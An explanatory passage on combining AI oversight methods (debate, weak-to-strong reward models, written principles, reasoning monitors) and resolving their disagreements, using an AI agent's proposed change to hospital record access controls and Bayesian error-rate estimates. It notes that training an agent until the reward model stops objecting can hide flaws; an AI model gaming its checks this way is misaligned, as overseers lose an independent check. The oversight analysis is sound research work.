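A laboratory that used a full hybrid would need a rule for when its parts disagree. Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to the software that controls who can open a hospital's patient records, and claims the change is safe. Two debaters argue about whether it is, and the judge approves the change. A strong reward model, trained on human labels with a weak-to-strong technique, rejects it without giving a reason. Leike's list includes checks of this kind but no rule for resolving a conflict between them.

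A developer who trusts debate would accept the change. The opposing debater should have found any flaw and won, whereas the reward model may have rejected the change because of something irrelevant, such as an unusual coding style. Before accepting it, this developer might show the debaters the rejection and ask one of them to look for a reason.

A developer who trusts generalization would reject the change, because the strong reward model may have noticed a problem that the judge couldn't follow or the debaters couldn't explain. Google DeepMind itself accepts that a model may have reasons it can't put into words, such as patterns learned from a very large dataset. Such reasons are difficult for debate to handle, because it can inform the judge only through arguments.

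Someone who trusts written principles would ask whether the dispute is about a rule or a fact. If the reward model was trained on judgments from labellers who disliked any wider access to records, but the hospital's policy allows it in emergencies, an AI grader given the policy could settle the dispute. The policy wouldn't help if the dispute were about what the code does. A developer who trusts monitoring would read the agent's reasoning for signs that it had detected a flaw, but finding none wouldn't rule out a flaw the agent had missed.

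Developers can write the first two positions as estimates of how often each part is wrong. Suppose 80% of proposed changes are safe, and the judge approves 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. The developer who trusts debate thinks the reward model is mediocre and rejects 20% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe ones. If the judge and the reward model make their mistakes independently, the probability that the disputed change is safe is

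$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.77$$

The developer who trusts generalization thinks the reward model rejects only 5% of safe changes and 90% of unsafe ones, which gives

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.3 \times 0.9} = 0.40$$

Both developers have the same protocol and the same two verdicts, but one believes the change is probably safe and the other believes it probably isn't.

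Whether this affects the decision depends on how the harm of accepting an unsafe change compares with the benefit of accepting a safe one. If the harm is twice the benefit, the first developer should accept the change and the second should reject it. If the harm is ten times the benefit, both should reject it. The two estimates lead to different decisions only when the ratio of harm to benefit is between about 0.7 and 3.4.

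For very dangerous actions, then, a rule requiring both parts to approve could satisfy both laboratories. They would still disagree about how many safe changes it would block. The first developer expects it to block a fifth of those the judge approves, and the second expects a twentieth. A laboratory that expects the higher figure has more reason to put its effort into debate and eventually drop the reward model.

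Developers also have to decide what to do with disputed answers. If they trained the agent until the reward model stopped rejecting its work, the disagreement would disappear whether or not the flaws did, and the reward model would no longer be an independent check. They could instead leave disputed cases out of training, but this may remove the hard questions, as filtering doubtful labels did.

Sending the disputed cases to experts would be better where experts can settle them. The judge would approve and the reward model would reject about 1,860 of 10,000 proposed changes under the first developer's estimates, and about 900 under the second's. The developers could count these cases to see which estimate was closer without knowing any correct answers, but many other combinations of error rates would produce the same count. Expert verdicts on a random sample of the disputed cases would show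 how often the judge and the reward model were each right.

This works only for questions that experts can answer. For harder questions, developers would have to assume that the error rates stay the same. That is also an assumption about generalization, so a laboratory that chose debate to avoid depending on generalization would still have to rely on some generalization to decide when to believe the judge.
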